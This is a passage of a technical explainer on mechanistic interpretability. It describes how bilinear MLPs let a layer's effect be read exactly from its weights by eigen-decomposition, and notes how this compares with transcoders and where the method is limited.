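Many of these problems arise because a transcoder only approximates the MLP. An alternative is to build the model with MLPs whose own weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a type that uses multiplication in place of a function such as GeLU. Its hidden layer computes

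g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit is the product of two weighted sums of the input.

Suppose a later component reads the MLP's output along one direction. What it receives can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed entirely from the weights. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors vₖ and eigenvalues λₖ gives

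xᵀQx = sum over k of λₖ · (vₖ · x)².

This is exact for every input, so there is no reconstruction error and no training data to choose. It is mainly useful when a few terms matter much more than the rest, and Pearce and colleagues found interpretable structure with few important terms in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also report that bilinear MLPs perform competitively with other designs.

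The effect of a head still depends on the prompt. If h is what the head adds to the MLP's input and c is everything else, removing the head takes away

2 · cᵀQh + hᵀQh.

The first term contains c, the rest of the input. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies two numbers and head A adds 1.0 to the first. If the second number is 0.5, 2.0 or −1.0, the product changes by 0.5, 2.0 or −1.0, respectively. The effect varies more than in the ReLU example and can change sign, but there is no threshold, and the formula gives the exact effect without approximating the MLP.

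Attention patterns and any normalisation still change from prompt to prompt, as they do with transcoders. The larger limitation is that a developer has to choose bilinear MLPs before training. The GeLU layers of GPT-2 small can't be rewritten as bilinear layers, so for existing models like it, researchers still have to check a transcoder's account against the original MLP.
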